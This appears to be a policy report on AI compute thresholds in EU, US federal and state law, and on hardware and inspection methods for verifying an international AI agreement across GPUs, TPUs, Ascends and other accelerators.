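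Some of the Act's supporters, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about compute use and test results. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The Commission already has some of the expertise, because it chose members of its independent scientific panel partly for their knowledge of compute measurement. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

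A legal dispute could also limit what developers have to declare. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption means the Act doesn't cover the testing of unreleased models. The Commission, however, considers a model's life to start with its main pre-training run and expects developers to notify it before training finishes. A company that trained a powerful model only for its own use might argue that it had nothing to declare.

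### Thresholds in American law

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Companies also had to report any data-centre cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. President Trump revoked the order before BIS had finalised a rule that would have made the reports routine.

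The duty to report clusters would have been especially useful for overseeing companies that own their chips. Google would have had to declare a large TPU cluster even if it never sold or rented out a chip. The order didn't specify a number format, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold depended on which format was used. The threshold equalled about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or about 43,000 TPUv7 chips at 16-bit and 22,000 at 8-bit.

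California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI rules like these, but Congress has not passed such a law.

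Neither state makes developers report how much compute they used or which chips they own. Each developer determines whether it has passed the threshold. Uncertainty about chips matters more in these states than in the EU because fewer models are far above the 10²⁶ threshold. Suppose a run on TPUs used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, three times as many as in the Llama 3.1 example. An outsider who knew only the number of chips and the training time could estimate anywhere from about 6 × 10²⁵ to 2.9 × 10²⁶. The revenue test is much easier to check because large companies have audited accounts.

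Another approach is to place evaluators inside frontier laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would do this, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. Evaluators could examine models and training logs directly, so they wouldn't need records of chip sales, and it would matter little whether a run used GPUs, TPUs or both.

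Evaluators would still depend on the laboratory to show them everything it was running, which is hard to confirm in a company with hundreds of thousands of chips and many projects. Amodei has an interest in the details of the law because it would apply to his own company and its competitors. Any such law would have to define which laboratories must admit evaluators. If it used a compute threshold, as California and New York do, coverage would again depend on the developer's own estimate, although a frontier laboratory would find it hard to pass as a small one.

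## Proposals to verify an international agreement across different chips

The EU and American rules apply to companies that a government can question and fine. An agreement between rival states would need stronger evidence, because each government would have to check for itself that the other wasn't secretly training forbidden models.

No agreement of this kind exists. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Chinese and Western researchers have begun to study verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues,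 2026) concludes that the proposed mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing before both countries could accept them.

### Where enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, which would require governments to act.

- Bring every newly made AI chip into a monitored facility.
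- Find existing chips that their owners have hidden.
- Stop the owners of monitored chips from misusing them.

They sorted the measures in eight published proposals into these groups and found that the proposals concentrate on misuse.

One proposal argues that governments could keep track of new chips because so few factories make them. Inspectors would follow each accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement and would halt production at any factory they couldn't track. This would still work if dangerous models came to need much less compute, because inspectors would record every chip regardless of the size of the cluster it joined. The proposal also argues that misuse is manageable because inspectors who control a building can cut its power as a last resort.

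Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the compute needed falls. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A cluster of 1,000 can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

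Better algorithms make verification harder. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 H100s today, 1,000 would be enough in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. Satellites could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, but they would probably miss one of 1,000.

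To estimate how many chips could be hidden now, Koopmanschap and Barten start from the 4.5 million that Epoch AI couldn't trace to an owning company. They expect investigators could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s running at 30% of peak speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine hours. Hiding even 100,000 chips in one place would be difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule it out.

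The analysis covers only technical feasibility. It sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and it doesn't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It also treats all AI accelerators alike. This matters little for counting chips, but several of the proposed tools depend heavily on who designed the chip.

### What each new design would require

The UN Scientific Advisory Board distinguishes between controlling the movement of AI hardware and modifying its design. A greater variety of chips has little effect on movement controls but a large effect on design modifications.

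The table compares six tools. The lead times come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. The readiness ratings come from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, in which Samar Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. "Near-term" means that a tool needs engineering but no fundamental research.

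| Tool | Extra work for each new chip design | Lead time | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and chip registry | Inspectors classify the chip and rate its speed | Under 1 year for the registry | Near-term |
| Security features inside the chip | The designer changes the chip and firmware, and inspectors vet both | 3–5 years | Requires R&D |
| Sealed enclosure with a secure processor | Engineers adapt the enclosure and its connections | 2–3 years | Requires R&D |
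| Limits on network links | Negotiators may have to adjust the limit | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Re-running declared work | Inspectors obtain the same chips and software | 1–5 years | Requires R&D |
| On-site inspectors | Staff learn to recognise the chip and its software | Available now | Currently deployable |

### Counting chips at the factory

Production records can stay nearly the same across chip designs. The US foundry rule already relies on facts that a foundry knows regardless of who designed the chip, such as the manufacturing process and the size of the die. Under a treaty, inspectors could count Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs at the same TSMC factories. If China signed and opened SMIC's factories to inspectors, they could also count newly made Ascend chips, whose numbers foreign governments can now only estimate.

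Inspectors would still have to decide which wafers contain AI accelerators, and a wider variety of designs makes that harder. Checking whether the finished chip uses high-bandwidth memory would miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which probably contains none. A test based on transistor count is harder to evade but also catches large processors unrelated to AI, which inspectors would have to examine individually.

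Barnett considers tracking new production much easier than finding chips already sold, but warns that it would become substantially harder if chipmaking spread to more companies and places. A factory like Elon Musk's planned Terafab would add another site to inspect, but it would matter less under a treaty than it does now because inspectors would have a legal right to enter it.

A chip registry lists the identity, owner and location of each accelerator. The registry's operators would also have to add the speed of each new design, because treaty proposals set limits in common units. Scher and colleagues, for example, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (about seven TPUv7 chips or 32 Ascend 950s) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors could measure the speed of a sample themselves instead of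 relying on the designer's specifications.

Custom chips can be easier to register than Nvidia's. Google could declare all its TPUs from its own records, and none of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI couldn't trace is a TPU.

### Security features inside the chip

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification: features built into AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that the built-in features could give inspectors the fullest view of how someone uses a chip. These features also depend most on the chip's designer.

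Proposals to verify an agreement across different chips need secure boot, which makes a chip run only approved firmware and system software. They would also benefit from Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data without either seeing the other's information. An inspector could use it to test a model without learning its weights. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore have all built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the existing versions.

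The chip's vendor normally decides which firmware secure boot will accept. When Meta's data centre uses Nvidia GPUs, the vendor is at least a different company from the one being inspected. But Google writes the firmware for its TPUs and also owns and uses them. A Chinese inspector who relied on a TPU's security features to check Google would be trusting software that Google wrote. An American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei's Ascends.

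Baker and colleagues suggest that changing the cryptographic keys could transfer the vendor's power to approve software to the inspecting side. That wouldn't remove a backdoor in the circuits, so inspectors would also have to scan finished chips and compare them with the design files. Researchers don't yet have a reliable way to make this comparison. Even with one, inspectors would have to repeat the comparison for every design, and each designer would have to hand over some of its most valuable secrets.

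Inspectors may also want chips to count their own operations. Ansari describes three ways to do it.

- The designer spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the die. Each block uses up an allowance as the chip works and shuts down part of the chip unless a regulator renews the allowance. Ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors.
- The designer adapts counters that the chip already has. The H100, for example, can track its own FLOP. This is the cheapest option, but engineers made the counters for debugging, and an owner could tamper with them through the firmware.
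- A separate processor in a sealed enclosure watches everything that enters and leaves the chip.

The security blocks and the adapted counters require every designer to cooperate. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms like these, and that enough chips would contain them after another four years. If every designer started in January 2027, the mechanisms would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035. Designers release new accelerators every year or two, so inspectors would also have to check that the security features still worked in each new generation.

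### Devices outside the chip

An enclosure can hold a secure processor beside an accelerator and destroy the accelerator if someone tries to open it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing one would take one to two years, and that mass-producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another year. This is faster than redesigning accelerators because the secure processor can be a slow, simple chip. Fitting the enclosure also requires only temporary access to the hardware, which the owner can grant. Engineers would still have to adapt it to each type of server and its connections. For example, a monitor that reads traffic between Nvidia's GPUs wouldn't automatically be able to read traffic between Google's TPUs, which use a different network.

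Scher and Thiergart also propose allowing fast connections only within pods of, say, 128 chips, with slow links between pods. A pod could still run a finished model for users, because that requires sending and receiving little more than text. Training a large model across many pods would require them to exchange updates to the model constantly, which the slow links would prevent. Inspectors could install the limits with existing network equipment and check them with cameras, without seeing any code.

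A uniform limit of 128 chips would affect countries differently. A pod of 128 TPUv7s has the computing power of about 290 H100s, while a pod of 128 Ascend 950s has that of 64 H100s. The limit would leave Nvidia's racks of 72 GPUs intact but break up Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix systems. China would probably ask for a limit in H100-equivalents. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods for training over slow connections could make any such limit ineffective.

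A tap at the edge of the data centre avoids most of these differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on every link between a cluster and the outside world.

1. The device removes places in the traffic where the owner could hide messages, such as unused fields and unusual timing.
2. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the data that passes through, and sends only the hash to the inspectors.
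3. The owner keeps the original data.
4. The inspectors later pick hashes at random and ask the owner for the matching data, which goes to a secure facility that checks it against the work the owner declared.

If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. Each side can also use optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, to watch the parts of the device that the other side controls, so neither has to trust the other's processor.

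Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for sites with 100,000 accelerators or more. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Links to the outside world almost always use Ethernet, so the same device could work in a building full of TPUs, Trainium chips or Ascends. It doesn't directly stop a secret training run, but it makes it much harder to get the results out of the building. It also needs guards or cameras to stop people from adding a cable or carrying out a disk. Inspectors have to repeat some of the declared work to check it.

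### Re-running declared work

To let others check a training run, a developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the training data and settings. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random and repeat the training for each one, starting from the saved copy, to see whether it produces the next copy. They do this in a data centre that both sides trust, so the model stays secret. This takes far less compute than the original run.

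Re-running a developer's recorded work to check it could in principle work for any chip, but rounding differs between chips and compilers, so inspectors would need the same kind of chip and the same software as the developer. They can buy Nvidia's GPUs on the open market. Amazon doesn't plan to offer Trainium outside its own cloud until late 2027, so until then inspectors would need Amazon's help to check work done on its chips. They could reduce the risk of receiving doctored chips by choosing them at random from Amazon's racks. Accepting approximate matches instead would give a dishonest developer more room to falsify the record.

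Even if the declared work is genuine, inspectors have to show that the chips had no time left for anything else. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips that performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations may be recomputed intermediate results or part of a secret run.

Custom chips make this accounting harder. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at full speed. It declares work that used 40% of this and persuades inspectors that its chips can't exceed that. If the chips could reach 50%, the developer could use another 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for undeclared work, which is 26 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors could challenge such a claim about H100s much more easily than one about a new accelerator that only its designer uses. Baker and colleagues list estimating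 a cluster's maximum utilisation as an open research problem, and inspectors would need an estimate for each type of chip.

### Inspectors

Human inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers, install cameras and confirm that a machine has no power, whoever made the hardware. To find out what the chips are computing, inspectors may need to read the code, and an expert on CUDA would need help with Google's XLA or Huawei's CANN.

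Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to reduce how much code inspectors see. The owner runs an approved program while inspectors read its code and record its power use and network traffic. Afterwards, inspectors watch only those measurements and ask to see the code again if the pattern changes. Inspectors could set up this monitoring on site for any chip without knowing its design in advance, but they would have to repeat the recording whenever the owner changed the hardware or made major software changes.

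Whistleblower programmes and interviews can also be used with any chip design. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple to set up but uncertain in effect, because a government could choose loyal staff for a secret project.

Barnett suggests that if inspectors can't verify what a group of chips is doing, a state could switch the chips off or disconnect them and let its rivals confirm that it has done so. This works for every accelerator, but the owner loses all the legitimate work the chips could have done.

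These simpler methods may be enough for some agreements. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Verifying some would need only existing hardware, while others would require large investments in new equipment.

### Many designs or many buyers

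One argument that a variety of chips makes verification harder is the number of designers. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Huawei and Cambricon all have accelerators in use or close to it. Inspectors who relied on features inside the chip would have to vet nine sets of circuits and firmware, and repeat the work for each new generation. Every designer also has engineers who could insert a backdoor. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from a hostile state, because a secret change during design or manufacturing affects every chip in a production run, while physical attacks on finished chips must be repeated on each one. On the other hand, a backdoor in one company's design would compromise only that company's chips, whereas a flaw in Nvidia's could undermine most of the system.

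The opposing view is that a few integrated firms are easier to regulate than thousands of buyers. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that each signatory require its own AI chip makers to meet standards at least as strict as the American ones. The companies responsible for the chips would report their computing to a national agency and an international one. Seven of the nine designers above are American and two are Chinese, so two governments could impose the standards on all of them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own many of the chips they would have to report on. But governments would first have to find the buyers of GPUs that Nvidia has already sold.

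The second argument is stronger for the problem that matters most. As Baker and colleagues point out, a cheat will choose the check that is easiest to beat, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If that part is finding hidden chips, a company that keeps its accelerators in its own buildings makes them easier to find. Its unusual designs mainly make it harder to monitor chips whose location inspectors already know, and for those chips inspectors can fall back on cameras, network devices or turning off the power.

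This reasoning depends on reliable records of what each company received before the agreement began. Inspectors could compare Google's declaration with the records of TSMC, Broadcom and the memory makers, which are in several countries. The designer, the foundry and most of the customers for Huawei's newer chips are all in China, so if the Chinese government wanted to hide 50,000 Ascends, it could ask all of them to change their records. American negotiators would therefore have more reason to worry about Ascends that SMIC made before the agreement than about the difficulty of understanding CANN.

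Commercial secrecy, which Koopmanschap and Barten set aside, is an obstacle to both approaches. Google might let foreign inspectors count its TPUs but refuse to show them the chip's design. The parties could let each company choose between opening its designs and accepting more intrusive inspections. A company whose chips nobody could verify might have to leave them switched off, which would give designers a commercial reason to build verification into the next generation.
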